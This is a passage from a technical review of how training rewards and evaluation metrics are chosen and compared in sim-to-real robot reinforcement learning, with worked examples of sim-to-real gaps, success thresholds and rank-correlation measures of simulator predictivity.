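Here e_xy and e_z are the horizontal and vertical distances from the target at each step, and d_xy and d_z are the dimensions of the arena. The formula uses only the target and the cube's position, which the platform estimates. It gives the same value whether the cube is too high or too low by the same distance. It gives different values for horizontal misses of 3 cm and 15 cm, while r_xy is −1 for both.

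The researchers reported scores for three policies, each over ten episodes. One pinched the cube between two fingertips, one cradled it with all three forearms, and one only pushed it along the floor. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Simulation (mean ± standard deviation) | Real robot (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | −20,399 ± 3,799 | −22,137 ± 3,671 |
| Cradling | −6,349 ± 1,039 | −14,207 ± 2,160 |
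| Pinching | −6,198 ± 1,840 | −11,489 ± 3,790 |

The cradling and pinching policies performed almost equally well in simulation. On the robot, pinching's total error rose by 85% and cradling's more than doubled. Pushing got only 9% worse but was still the worst of the three. The team noticed that the real cube seemed to slide more freely than the simulated one and that a fingertip sometimes pinned it against the wall. As a workaround, the robot made seven random movements whenever the cube had missed its horizontal target for 50 consecutive steps.

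The team submitted the pinching policy, which won with an official score of −11,586. The runner-up scored −14,714.

For their learning curves, McCarthy and colleagues used another measure, the share of episodes that ended with the cube at its last target. The project therefore used a reward to train the policy, this success rate to track its progress, and an official score to compare it with others.

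### Penalties that serve transfer

Regularisation terms are added to the reward mainly to make the policy work on hardware. Liao and colleagues call their three penalties critical for matching simulation to reality, but they use only three because more would hurt tracking.

A hardware test of 20 short attempts will reveal abrupt commands that make the robot shake, overheat or fall, but not ones that wear out a gearbox in a month.

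In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing these penalties. They trained a simulated 80 kg humanoid to copy human movements, using a reward with four parts: tracking, physical limits, effort and smoothness over time. The tracking and physical-limit parts require the robot to follow the movement without, for example, exceeding its torque limits or letting its feet slip, while the effort and smoothness parts encourage gentle control. The researchers removed the effort and smoothness parts and tested the policy on movements that were not in its training data. A rollout counted as a success if the robot stayed within fixed, fairly loose limits of the recorded movement throughout.

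| Where training encouraged smoothness | Success, ordinary movements | Success, harder movements | Action rate | Action jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Nowhere | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 | 2.01 |
| Separate loss on the network's outputs | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Removing the penalties cut failures on the harder movements from 8.2% to 4.7%, so the penalties had been preventing the robot from doing part of its task. But the action rate, which is the average squared change between one action and the next, nearly tripled, and action jerk, a related measure of abruptness, quadrupled. If only success had been reported, the change would have looked like a clear improvement.

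High-frequency variation in the actions increased in 4,309 of 4,319 clips, so the roughness was not due to a few difficult movements. On average, the share of variation at 8 to 25 Hz rose from 0.9% to 6.3%.

The variant in the last row leaves the effort and smoothness penalties out of the reward. Instead, the training loss penalises the square of the second difference of the network's outputs, where the second difference is μ(t+1) − 2μ(t) + μ(t−1). An output that rises steadily through 0, 1, 2, 3 has a second difference of zero, so a fast kick can go unpenalised. An output that flickers through 0, 1, 0, 1 has second differences of −2 and 2, so it is penalised. An ordinary penalty on the action rate penalises both sequences equally.

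Jiang and colleagues consider the policy with no smoothness penalties unfit for deployment. That judgment is reasonable, but they have no systematic results from a physical robot to test it. Their recommended final policy has an action rate of 1.03, nearly twice the rate under the ordinary reward. It is unknown whether the safe limit lies between 1.03 and 1.46 and, if so, where.

The smoothness measures also largely miss the slow side-to-side sway of some final policies. The action changes only slightly at each step, so the sway adds little to the action rate or the second difference.

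### Comparing methods that trained on different rewards

Some of the teams that McCarthy and colleagues beat used traditional control techniques instead of reinforcement learning. Such an entry may have no training reward, so the organisers needed a score that didn't depend on how a team built its controller.

Comparisons between learned policies raise the same problem. In *Video2Sim2Real*, Oiu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used human videos to teach a robot hand seven everyday tasks, such as placing fruit and passing a book. They compared their method in simulation with five reinforcement learning approaches, and trained each of the five with two rewards. The first was for moving the object as the person in the video had. The second added bonuses for approaching, touching and lifting it.

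A policy can collect more reward under the second scheme simply because that scheme has more terms. The researchers therefore compared every policy on success rate, safety rate and jerk. A run counts as safe if the robot avoids undesired collisions and stays consistent with the demonstrated behaviour.

Residual reinforcement learning, one of the five approaches, trains a policy to correct the movement copied from the video. With the extra bonuses, the policy's average success rate rose from 49.5% to 52.9%, but its safety rate fell from 42.9% to 29.0% and its arm jerk rose from 39.9 to 58.6. Results varied so widely between tasks that these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, choosing between the two versions by success rate alone would select the less safe one.

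### Outcomes that people can judge

Nobody can estimate the sum of a robot's squared joint accelerations by watching it, but most people can tell whether it has screwed in a light bulb. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) counts a simulated bulb as screwed in when it has turned through more than one full rotation. On the physical robot, the bulb lights up, so an observer can see the outcome without access to the angle that the simulator records.

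People can disagree even about whether a robot succeeded, as they did about the robot pouring ice, but a written criterion can settle that. An observer who had to score smoothness, force and accuracy and combine the scores with fixed weights could make many more kinds of error.

Researchers sometimes report a simpler metric than the training reward even when an instrument can measure the outcome directly. *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known early example from outside mainstream robotics, a controller trained for the Loon project. Loon's balloons had to stay near a point on the ground by rising or sinking into different winds. The reward was highest within 50 km of that point, fell with distance beyond that range, and included a deduction for using power. The main reported metric was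 the share of time a balloon spent within 50 km of the point.

In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) controlled the coils of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They combined several measures of the plasma, including its shape and current, into one training reward. For the experiments on the real machine, they reported errors in the current and in the position of the plasma's boundary, which a plasma physicist can judge without knowing the reward.

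### Measuring costs separately

A success rate doesn't measure how hard the robot pushed, how much energy it used, what it bumped into or how roughly it moved. Researchers can record these as separate evaluation metrics without adding them to the training reward, as Oiu and colleagues did with safety and jerk. Their method, which corrects the robot's pose at a few key moments and interpolates between them, averaged 91.4% success in simulation, with a safety rate of 100% and an arm jerk of 3.7.

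The main comparison on the physical robot gives only the success rate. The proposed method succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, compared with 11 of 70 for an alternative that located objects with a pre-trained vision model. Safety would have been harder to assess than in simulation, where software can check every collision. But teams could often report jerk with little extra work, because it can be calculated from the joint angles that a robot arm already measures.

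Contact force is another good candidate for an evaluation metric. A simulator can record dangerous forces, such as those applied by the robot that scratched a patient's itch, even if the reward ignores them. On hardware, engineers need a force sensor at or near the point of contact, but they can install it just for the evaluation because the policy doesn't have to use it.

Keeping a cost out of the training reward also avoids rewarding the policy for lowering the measured cost without lowering the real one. This advantage shrinks if engineers repeatedly use the same measure to choose between policies.

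Separate metrics can disagree about which policy is best. Da and colleagues describe a composite evaluation reward that adds them up:

R = ψ₁ + ψ₂ + …

Each ψ is one evaluation metric. This R is not the reward that the policy trained on, although both are called "reward".

A composite gives a single ranking, but somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose an evaluator scores the three policies of Jiang and colleagues by their success on the harder movements, as a fraction, minus w times their action rate. For the policies with no smoothness penalties and with penalties in the reward, the scores are

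0.9533 − 1.4634w and 0.9181 − 0.5447w

Of these two policies, the one with no smoothness penalties scores higher if w is below about 0.038. The policy with the separate loss scores 0.9339 − 0.5627w, which is the highest of the three for any w between about 0.02 and 0.88. The policy with no smoothness penalties scores highest below that range, and the one with penalties in the reward scores highest above it. The data don't determine the right value of w, because nobody has measured how much damage a given action rate does to the robot. Publishing the separate numbers lets readers apply their own weights.

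### Training on the success condition

Some evaluations on hardware do not simplify the reward. In *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023), a later competition in which teams learned from recorded data, the organisers ran each policy on physical robots and scored it by its total reward over all time steps. They did not divide the total by the length of the episode, so the lifting task, which had longer episodes, counted for more than the pushing task. They intended this because lifting was harder. A cumulative reward can serve as the metric if organisers can calculate it on the robot and use the same reward for every team.

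Yu and colleagues instead make the training reward almost as simple as the test. They trained an arm with a four-fingered hand on eight tasks. In most tasks, the policy earns 10 points for meeting the success condition that the researchers use in evaluation, such as lifting a bottle to a height of 25 cm. The only other terms common to all tasks are light penalties on joint velocity and on changes in action. The task of placing a plate in a dish rack also includes a small reward for returning the arm to its starting position.

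Even here the match is not exact, because discounting makes an earlier success worth more, while the success rate does not measure speed. The trained policies finished their tasks in 36.8% less time on average than the policies they started from.

Those starting policies make such a bare reward workable. The researchers first recorded 890 demonstrations of a person controlling the real arm and hand. For each task, they trained a base policy to imitate the demonstrations. This policy is a generative model that turns a camera observation and some random numbers into an action. Different numbers give different actions, all similar to what the person did. The researchers then froze the base policy and used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a second, "steering" policy, which chooses the numbers instead of leaving them to chance. Their main version can also slightly correct the resulting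 action.

The steering policy can therefore choose mainly among movements like those a person has already made with the real robot. Shaping terms become less necessary because the base policy already produces approximate reaching and grasping movements. The base policy rarely succeeded in the simulator, where conditions varied widely. Its success rate averaged 1.8% and rounded to zero on four of the eight tasks. But the researchers ran 4,096 simulations in parallel, so even a policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would produce about four successes in each batch.

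Most regularisation terms also become less necessary, because the hardware can already perform the demonstrated movements. A comparison with FPO, which improves the base policy in simulation without restricting it to such movements, suggests that this restriction matters. On average, FPO's policies succeeded in 61.8% of simulated attempts but only 17.8% of real ones. The unmodified base policies succeeded in 37.8% of real attempts, and the steered policies in 89.9%. In a task where the hand pushes a ball into a goal, FPO's policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked in 91% of simulated attempts but only 20% of real ones. A reward for getting the ball into the goal doesn't discourage hitting the table, so the training method has to do this in another way.

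The averages cover eight tasks with only 8 to 24 real attempts each, so the result for any single task is imprecise. But the difference between the averages is much too large to be due to chance.

The method can fail if the demonstrations lack a movement that the task needs. Yu and colleagues trained two base policies to pinch a cube, each with the same number of demonstrations. One set included 40 extra clean grasps, and the other included 40 recoveries from drops and misses. The recoveries did not improve the base policy itself, but after steering, the policy trained with them succeeded in every real attempt, compared with 40% for the policy that had seen only clean grasps. They also steered a bottle-grasping policy to pick up a carrot, which raised its success from 22% to 67%, but the same approach failed with a cup-grasping policy that had never learned to pinch.

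These policies stop learning before they reach the robot, so the researchers never need to calculate the training reward there. If learning continues on the robot, the algorithm needs a value for every reward term at each policy update. When the robot can't measure a term that the simulator provides, engineers must install an instrument, as the team with the humanoid on a treadmill did, estimate the term, or drop it.

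Basing a reward on estimates is risky because the policy may learn to exploit their errors. For example, a walking robot might estimate its speed from the movement of its legs, assuming that its feet don't slip. If the reward depends on this estimate, the robot can get as much reward by running on the spot on a slippery floor as by moving forward. An evaluator would notice at once, but the learning algorithm receives only the reward calculated from the estimate.

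A success condition is easier to supply than the 12 terms of Chen and colleagues' reward, which nobody could provide by hand at every control step. A light sensor could detect that the bulb is on, and for tasks without such a signal, a person could press a button at the end of each attempt. But a policy learns slowly from one yes or no per attempt, and a single robot can't make up for this by running thousands of attempts in parallel. Continued learning on hardware is therefore most practical when the policy already succeeds fairly often or when a cheap sensor can measure progress as well as success.

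## The sim-to-real gap as a number, and how the metric changes it

Once engineers have a metric that they can measure both in simulation and on hardware, they can calculate the sim-to-real gap. For a policy π and an evaluation metric ψ, Da and colleagues write it as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ_s and ψ_r are the simulated and real scores. A worse result on the robot makes G positive if the metric is a success rate, and negative if it is an error or a cost.

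Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference in physics and sensor readings between the two environments. A walking policy that copes with slippery floors can have a small performance gap even if the simulator's friction is badly wrong. G therefore depends on the policy, the metric and the test conditions, and a small value doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate.

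Some definitions of the gap drop its sign. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute difference between expected returns, and *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) squares the difference between success rates. Under either definition, a simulator that underestimates a policy's real performance can have the same gap as one that overestimates it, though only overestimation leads engineers to expect too much of the robot.

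Aljalbout and colleagues also describe the aim of transfer as minimising the performance gap. Taken literally, this would favour a policy that never moves, because it succeeds in 0% of attempts both in simulation and in the real world, so its gap is zero. The gap is useful only alongside the real-world score. For example, McCarthy and colleagues' cube-pushing policy had the smallest gap of their three policies but also the worst real-world score.

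### When the metric changes with the environment

Much of the theory of transfer assumes that the metric stays the same. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Karnan, Desai and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem as transfer between domains with different transition dynamics but the same rewards. The assumption holds exactly in the paper's experiments because the "real" world is a modified copy of the simulator, for example one where a hopping robot's torso is 27% heavier. On physical hardware it often fails, because the robot can't measure everything that the simulator's reward uses.

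Suppose that researchers publish a simulated score under metric A and a real score under metric B. The difference is

A_s − B_r = (A_s − B_s) + (B_s − B_r)

The difference A_s − B_s comes from changing the metric within the simulator, and B_s − B_r comes from moving from the simulator to the real world. Only the second is a sim-to-real gap. Separating the two requires B_s, which engineers can usually get by rescoring the simulated rollouts with metric B.

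*Embedded Sim-to-Real Visual Servoing* (2026), which tests a robot arm that drops shapes through matching openings, reports simulated outcomes for each learned policy separately, over 1,000 episodes, but real outcomes for the whole task, over 50 trials per strategy. A real trial with the learned policies succeeds only if one policy reaches the object, a script grasps and lifts it, another policy reaches the opening, and the object goes through without an abort. If each stage worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task would succeed in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of trials. Comparing that 81% with a simulated 95% would suggest a gap of 14 points even if the simulator were perfect.

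The metric can also change depending on who or what judges success. As *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) points out, people usually record successes on real robots, while large simulated tests need an automatic rule. A person and a program may apply the same written criterion and still disagree about borderline cases. Evaluators can measure this disagreement by having the person judge videos of simulated rollouts too.

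### How a threshold sets the size of the gap

Even when evaluators use the same metric in simulation and in reality, its details can determine the measured gap. Suppose a robot places an object on a mark, with final errors spread evenly from 0 to 2 cm in simulation and from 1 to 5 cm in reality. An attempt succeeds if the error is within a threshold.

| Threshold | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Gap |
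|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 2 cm | 100% | 25% | 75 points |
| 3 cm | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 4 cm | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 5 cm | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Every row uses the same robot and simulator. The measured gap is zero with a 5 cm threshold and as large as possible with a 2 cm threshold. Below 2 cm, the gap shrinks again because the policy starts to fail in simulation too.

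The mean error needs no threshold. It rises from 1 cm in simulation to 3 cm in reality, so G is −2 cm. The area under a plot of the success gap against the threshold equals this 2 cm increase, so the change in mean error adds up the success gaps at every threshold, including ones that don't matter for the task. If the object must land within 2 cm of the mark to be usable, the 75-point gap is the relevant one.

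In this example, a change of metric can also cancel the gap. If researchers score the simulator with a 1 cm threshold and the robot with a 3 cm threshold, both succeed 50% of the time. Loosening the simulator's threshold to 3 cm raises its success rate from 50% to 100%, so the change of metric contributes −50 points to the gap. The change of environment at 3 cm contributes +50 points, so the published scores show no gap.

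### Six metrics on one boat

Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, applied the same metrics in simulation and in the real world. They trained a policy in simulation to steer a small twin-hulled boat over floating waste, which a net between the hulls would catch. For the comparison, they programmed target positions instead of using camera detections, so differences in image recognition couldn't affect the result. They tested 15 targets under each of 14 conditions, for a total of 210 trials in a second simulator and 210 matching trials on the water.

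A trial counted as a success if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach. The researchers also measured time, path deviation, excess turning, final distance and "energy", which is the total effort commanded from the two thrusters per metre of distance to the target. The table gives the averages for six of the conditions.

| Condition | Success, simulation / water | Final distance, simulation / water | Effort, simulation / water |
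|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% / 100% | 2 cm / 4 cm | 32.5 / 32.9 |
| Off-centre load | 100% / 100% | 2 cm / 4 cm | 35.6 / 41.0 |
| Moderate combination of disturbances | 100% / 100% | 3 cm / 4 cm | 38.6 / 45.6 |
| Strong combination of disturbances | 100% / 100% | 4 cm / 7 cm | 57.1 / 54.9 |
| Right thruster at half strength | 100% / 93% | 3 cm / 8 cm | 52.2 / 53.1 |
| Trained without the thruster lag | 93% / 73% | 7 cm / 12 cm | 58.5 / 64.4 |

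The gap in success rate is zero in 11 of the 14 conditions because the boat succeeded in every trial, both in simulation and on the water. Success rate doesn't measure differences between successful trials. Under the moderate combination of disturbances, the boat used 18% more effort on the water than in simulation, which matters for estimating how long its battery will last.

A controller on the boat limits how fast the thruster commands can change, so a full reversal takes up to about two seconds. The policy in the last row was trained without this limit, then tested with it in the second simulator and on the water. It succeeded in 14 of 15 simulated trials and 11 of 15 real ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. But its excess turning was 2.22 radians in simulation and 2.15 on the water, so by that metric the simulator matched the boat closely.

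Some of the smaller gaps are hard to interpret. With no disturbance, the final distance doubles from 2 to 4 cm, but the boat's positioning system is accurate only to about 2 cm. The boat also steers by the same readings used to score it, so a steady offset in those readings would not show up as an error.

The simulated and physical disturbances don't match exactly either. For the off-centre load, the researchers attached 5.2 kg to the real boat, but in simulation they added 6.25 kg and increased one drag coefficient by half. They attribute the gap in effort to drag and shifts in the centre of mass that the simulator did not model, but part of the gap may come from how they represented the load.

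### Choices that hide a gap

Success criteria differ in when the goal condition has to hold. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains robots using a video-language model as the only source of reward, and counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the goal condition at any moment. This is a reasonable test of whether a policy has discovered the goal, but it can hide a difference between simulation and hardware. A simulated arm might stop on its target while the real arm swings through it, and both would count as successes.

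In one trial on the water, the boat with the weak thruster missed the target, turned round and reached it on a later pass. Batista and colleagues scored only the first approach, so they found a sim-to-real gap of 7 points. The gap would have been zero under a rule that counted reaching the target at any moment.

An any-moment rule also makes false successes from sensor noise more likely, because a single reading within the threshold is enough. Suppose an object stays 2.5 cm from its target, the threshold is 2 cm, and each position reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. One reading has a 16% chance of falling within the threshold. With 20 independent readings, the chance that at least one does is 97%.

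Other evaluations require the result to last. In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), a simulated humanoid must meet the success criterion for one second. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* checks only the last 100 frames (3.3 seconds) of an episode, and in two of its tasks the condition must hold for more than 30 of those frames.

Easy starting states can make the measured gap smaller. Suppose a policy always succeeds from easy states, both in simulation and in reality, but succeeds from difficult states 80% of the time in simulation and 40% in reality. The gap is 40 points for difficult states alone, 20 points in a test with equal numbers of both, and only 4 points in a test with nine easy states for every difficult one. Batista and colleagues trained their boat on targets in every direction but tested it on targets within 30 degrees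 of straight ahead. That range suits a boat whose camera points forward, but it leaves sharp turns towards targets behind the boat untested.

Researchers can also raise the real score by leaving out trials. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in 12 of 20 trials and fails in four, and an operator stops the other four for safety. Its success rate is 60%, or 75% if the researchers exclude the safety stops. The simulator has no operator, so the exclusion changes only the real score. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) counts emergency stops as failures, along with timeouts, false detections and entering forbidden areas. Help from a person also raises the score, because it turns a failure into a success. *WISE* (2026), a paper on improving VLA policies, allows no retries of failed attempts and no manual intervention once the policy has started.

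It is easy to miss that an error metric leaves out failures. For example, a drone might complete all ten simulated flights with a mean error of 5 cm, then crash in four of ten real flights and average 5 cm in the other six. If the metric counts only completed flights, the sim-to-real gap in mean error is zero.

### Choices that inflate a gap

As with the humanoid's tracking reward, sensor error can worsen the hardware score even when the robot performs perfectly. If a robot places an object exactly on target, and a camera measures the object's position with a random error of 1 cm (one standard deviation) along each horizontal axis, the average measured distance from the target is about 1.25 cm, compared with zero in simulation. Evaluators can calibrate the metric by adding the same random error to the simulated positions before they calculate the score.

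Different episode lengths can also create a gap. A robot that earns one point per step, at 50 steps a second, collects 1,000 points in a 20-second simulation and 500 in a 10-second hardware test, even if it moves the same way in both. A shorter time limit can lower success rates too, because a slow policy may finish in 20 seconds but not in 10.

Stopping an episode early magnifies a gap in total reward. If the real robot moves exactly as in simulation for five seconds and then falls, it collects a quarter of the total for a 20-second episode. The average reward per step up to the fall would show no gap. If the reward consists mostly of penalties, an early fall can look like an improvement. At −1 per step, the simulated robot scores −1,000 and the fallen one −250.

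### Differences that cancel

Batista and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the average of the absolute differences between matched simulated and real trials, so that a simulated result that is too high cannot offset one that is too low. However, the gaps in their results table equal the differences between the simulated and real averages, which can be small even when individual trials differ widely. For the moderate combination of disturbances, the table gives a gap of zero for excess turning. Under the published formula, this would require all 15 pairs to match almost exactly.

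In one condition, which combined the missing thruster lag with delayed position readings, the boat succeeded in 10 of 15 simulated trials and 9 of 15 real ones, a gap in success rate of 7 percentage points. But the simulator could have been wrong about as few as one target or as many as 11, depending on how many of the five simulated failures were on targets where the real boat also failed.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of manipulation tasks for a robot arm, reports both kinds of comparison. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. Among paired simulated and real episodes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot. The totals therefore differ by 47 successes, but the simulator gave the wrong outcome for 67 episodes.

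Some of these errors have known causes. The policy GR00T N1.7 put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily knock it out of place. In simulation, the researchers had also shrunk many of the larger objects to 70–90% of their real size.

Errors inside a simulator can also cancel each other out. If the simulated floor has too much grip and the simulated motors are too weak, a simulated walking robot may have the same average speed as the real one. The gap in speed will then be zero until someone tests the robot on a different floor.

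### When the simulated score is too low

*SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. That fits its own results, but it isn't a general rule.

Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, built a simulator from a short video of a robot's workspace. They tested three policies on two tasks: putting a block into a bowl, and putting a banana and a peach on a plate. Each policy had learned from 100 demonstrations per task, recorded by a person steering the real robot. They ran the same trained policies in the simulator and on the real robot, with matching object positions and identical success criteria, and gave each policy 15 trials per task.

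In five of the six comparisons, success was 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than on the robot, so G was negative. In the sixth, a poorly performing policy scored the same in both. Despite these gaps, the simulator ranked the three policies correctly on both tasks.

With 15 real trials, one trial changes the score by 6.7 points, so each gap amounts to only about one or two trials. All five gaps go in the same direction, which is better evidence than any single gap. If each gap had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone the same way about 6% of the time.

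A likely explanation is that the policies had trained on images and movements from the real workspace, so the simulator was the unfamiliar environment. Policies trained in a simulator have the advantage there instead, and they can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Scores that belong to different policies

The definition of G uses the same policy π in simulation and in the real world. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated and real tracking errors that look comparable but come from different policies.

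One study sought a single policy that could fly many drone designs with the same number of propellers. In simulation, the policy completed a looping path with 85% of 1,024 six-propeller designs, and its root-mean-square position error averaged 8.2 cm. On three real drones flying the same type of path, the mean errors were 13, 15 and 21 cm. Subtracting these numbers would suggest that the error grew by about 5 to 13 cm on hardware.

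The policy behind the 8.2 cm never flew a real drone. For hardware, the researchers trained another policy with noisy, delayed sensor readings and a different reward. In the notation used above, the apparent gap between simulated policy π₁ and deployed policy π₂ is

ψ_s(π₁) − ψ_r(π₂) = [ψ_s(π₁) − ψ_s(π₂)] + [ψ_s(π₂) − ψ_r(π₂)]

The bracket with two simulated scores measures the effect of changing the policy, and the other bracket is the gap. ψ_s(π₂), the deployed policy's error on the path in simulation, is missing. The only published simulated results for that policy show how it responds to a command to move half a metre, and there are no matching results from the real drones. G therefore can't be calculated from the published data for either policy.

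The deployed policy was trained with a different reward from the original one. A position error of 20 cm reduces the position reward by about 31% in the original version but only about 17% in the hardware version, which also has a penalty five times as large for changing the motor commands. The researchers chose these values to make the flight smoother, but this gave the deployed policy less incentive to track the path closely. Some of its extra error might therefore appear in simulation too.

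The returns are not comparable either. A drone that hovers perfectly with steady motors earns 37.75 points per step under the original reward and 21.75 under the hardware version. The change of metric alone would therefore lower the return for an identical flight by 42%.

The simulated average also covers a wide range of designs, while the real results cover three. Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors, so it is normally higher than a plain mean for the same flight. The three flights still show that the policy can fly real drones without further training. To calculate the gap, the researchers could simulate the deployed policy on those three designs, whose dimensions and masses they publish, and score it along the same path.

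*HumanoidToolBench* has a similar mismatch. Its simulated scores come from policies trained only on simulated demonstrations, while its real scores come from policies also trained on demonstrations from the real robot. The same model name appears in both sets of results, but the trained networks are different. If the extra training helps, comparing the two scores will understate the gap for the policy trained only in simulation.

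### Choosing which metric to subtract

Success rate is the easiest basis for G, because people can judge success on hardware and a percentage means the same thing in every task. But Aljalbout and colleagues note that two policies with the same success rate may differ greatly in robustness, and that some failures are much more serious than others. Success rates are most informative when the success threshold is based on what the task requires and the policy sometimes fails in simulation, the real world or both.

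Cumulative reward can reflect progress and efficiency as well as completion, but its units are arbitrary, so doubling every reward doubles G. Expressing the gap as a percentage doesn't fix this, because adding the same amount to both returns changes the percentage, as in the shaping example.

Discounting can also make the gap look small if researchers measure it by expected return, as in the definition by Aljalbout and colleagues. Suppose a robot earns a constant reward at 50 steps a second with a discount factor of 0.99. If it walks indefinitely in simulation but always falls after five seconds in reality, its discounted return is only 8% lower in reality. If researchers instead measured how often it stays upright for 20 seconds, the gap would be 100 percentage points.

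Task-specific measures, such as placement error or time to reach a goal, have physical units and can show that a policy is getting worse before it starts to fail. But they are hard to compare between tasks, and some have no obvious value for a failed attempt, such as arrival time for a robot that never reaches its goal. Batista and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring final distance when the boat crosses a line through the target, whether or not it passes close enough to succeed.

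For a placement task, researchers can publish the final error of every rollout, including failures, instead of only the number of successes. Readers can then calculate the gap at whatever threshold their application requires.

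## Whether simulated scores predict how policies rank on real robots

The sim-to-real gap describes one policy at a time. A team that has trained several policies but can test only a few on the robot needs to know whether a policy that beats another in the simulator will also beat it in reality. This depends on the simulator's predictivity, which is how well simulated scores predict real ones, and especially how well they predict the ranking of policies.

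The average gap between simulated and real scores doesn't determine predictivity. If four policies succeed in 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% of simulated attempts and in 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of real ones, the average gap is zero but the ranking is reversed. A simulator that adds 30 points to every policy's score has a large gap but still ranks them all correctly. Sato and colleagues' simulator also ranked three policies correctly while scoring most of them too low.

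Predictivity also differs from fidelity, which is how closely a simulator reproduces real images and physics. A crude simulator can rank policies well if its errors lower all their scores by about the same amount, while a flaw in a photorealistic simulator's physics can make its ranking wrong if only some policies benefit from it.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a team tests four policies both in simulation and on a robot.

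| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Rank in simulation | Rank in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 80% | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 60% | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 50% | 20% | 4 | 4 |

Write x_i for the simulated score of policy i, y_i for its real score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points (x_i, y_i) lie to a straight line:

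r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. The simulated scores average 0.7 and the real ones 0.4. The simulated scores differ from their average by 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, and the real ones by 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. Multiplying each policy's two differences and adding the results gives 0.06. The squared differences add up to 0.10 for each set of scores, so r = 0.06/√(0.10 × 0.10) = 0.6.

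The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. If there are no ties and d_i is the difference between policy i's two ranks, then for n policies

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

B and C are each one place out, so Σd_i² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) weighs each ranking mistake by its cost in real performance:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |y_i − y_j| · 1[(x_i < x_j) ≠ (y_i < y_j)]

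The bracket equals 1 when the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. MMRV is the average of each policy's worst ordering mistake, measured by the gap in real scores. The only mistake here is between B and C, whose real scores differ by 0.2. The four maxima are therefore 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which gives an MMRV of 0.1, where 0 is a perfect result.

If B and C had instead succeeded in 39% and 41% of real attempts, the ranks and therefore ρ would be the same. MMRV would fall to 0.01, because choosing B over C would lower the real success rate by only two percentage points, and r would rise to 0.87.

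MMRV comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that Li, Hsu and colleagues published in 2024. They built simulated versions of real robot set-ups and used them to test policies trained on real data. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on evaluating surgical robots, credits SIMPLER as the source of MMRV. The metric avoids a problem with each of two common correlation measures. Pearson correlation is unstable when several policies have similar real success rates, and Spearman correlation counts a swap of two near-equal policies as heavily as a serious error.

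But MMRV can never exceed the spread of the real scores, so a low value is reassuring only if the policies' real success rates differ substantially. If five policies succeed in 40%, 42%, 44%, 46% and 48% of real attempts and a simulator ranks them exactly backwards, MMRV is only 0.064.

### Nine navigation policies in a scanned laboratory

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that researchers should judge simulators primarily by how well they predict real-world performance rather than by realism, and ran an experiment to measure this. A small wheeled robot called LoCoBot had to drive to a point in an unfamiliar room, given the point's distance and direction. At each step, its policy chose to move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal after at most 200 steps and 40 collisions.

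The team set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a laboratory and scanned each one with a 3D camera to make a replica for Habitat, the simulator they were testing. They trained nine policies in simulated buildings, varying the sensors and training settings. Each policy then made five trips three times each in every arrangement, in both the replica and the laboratory. The 405 real attempts took 40.5 hours, while a simulated evaluation took less than a minute.

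The researchers scored every attempt on plain success and on success weighted by path length. The second metric gives a failed attempt zero and a successful one the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken. A robot that travels 10 m to its goal when the shortest path is 8 m scores 0.8.

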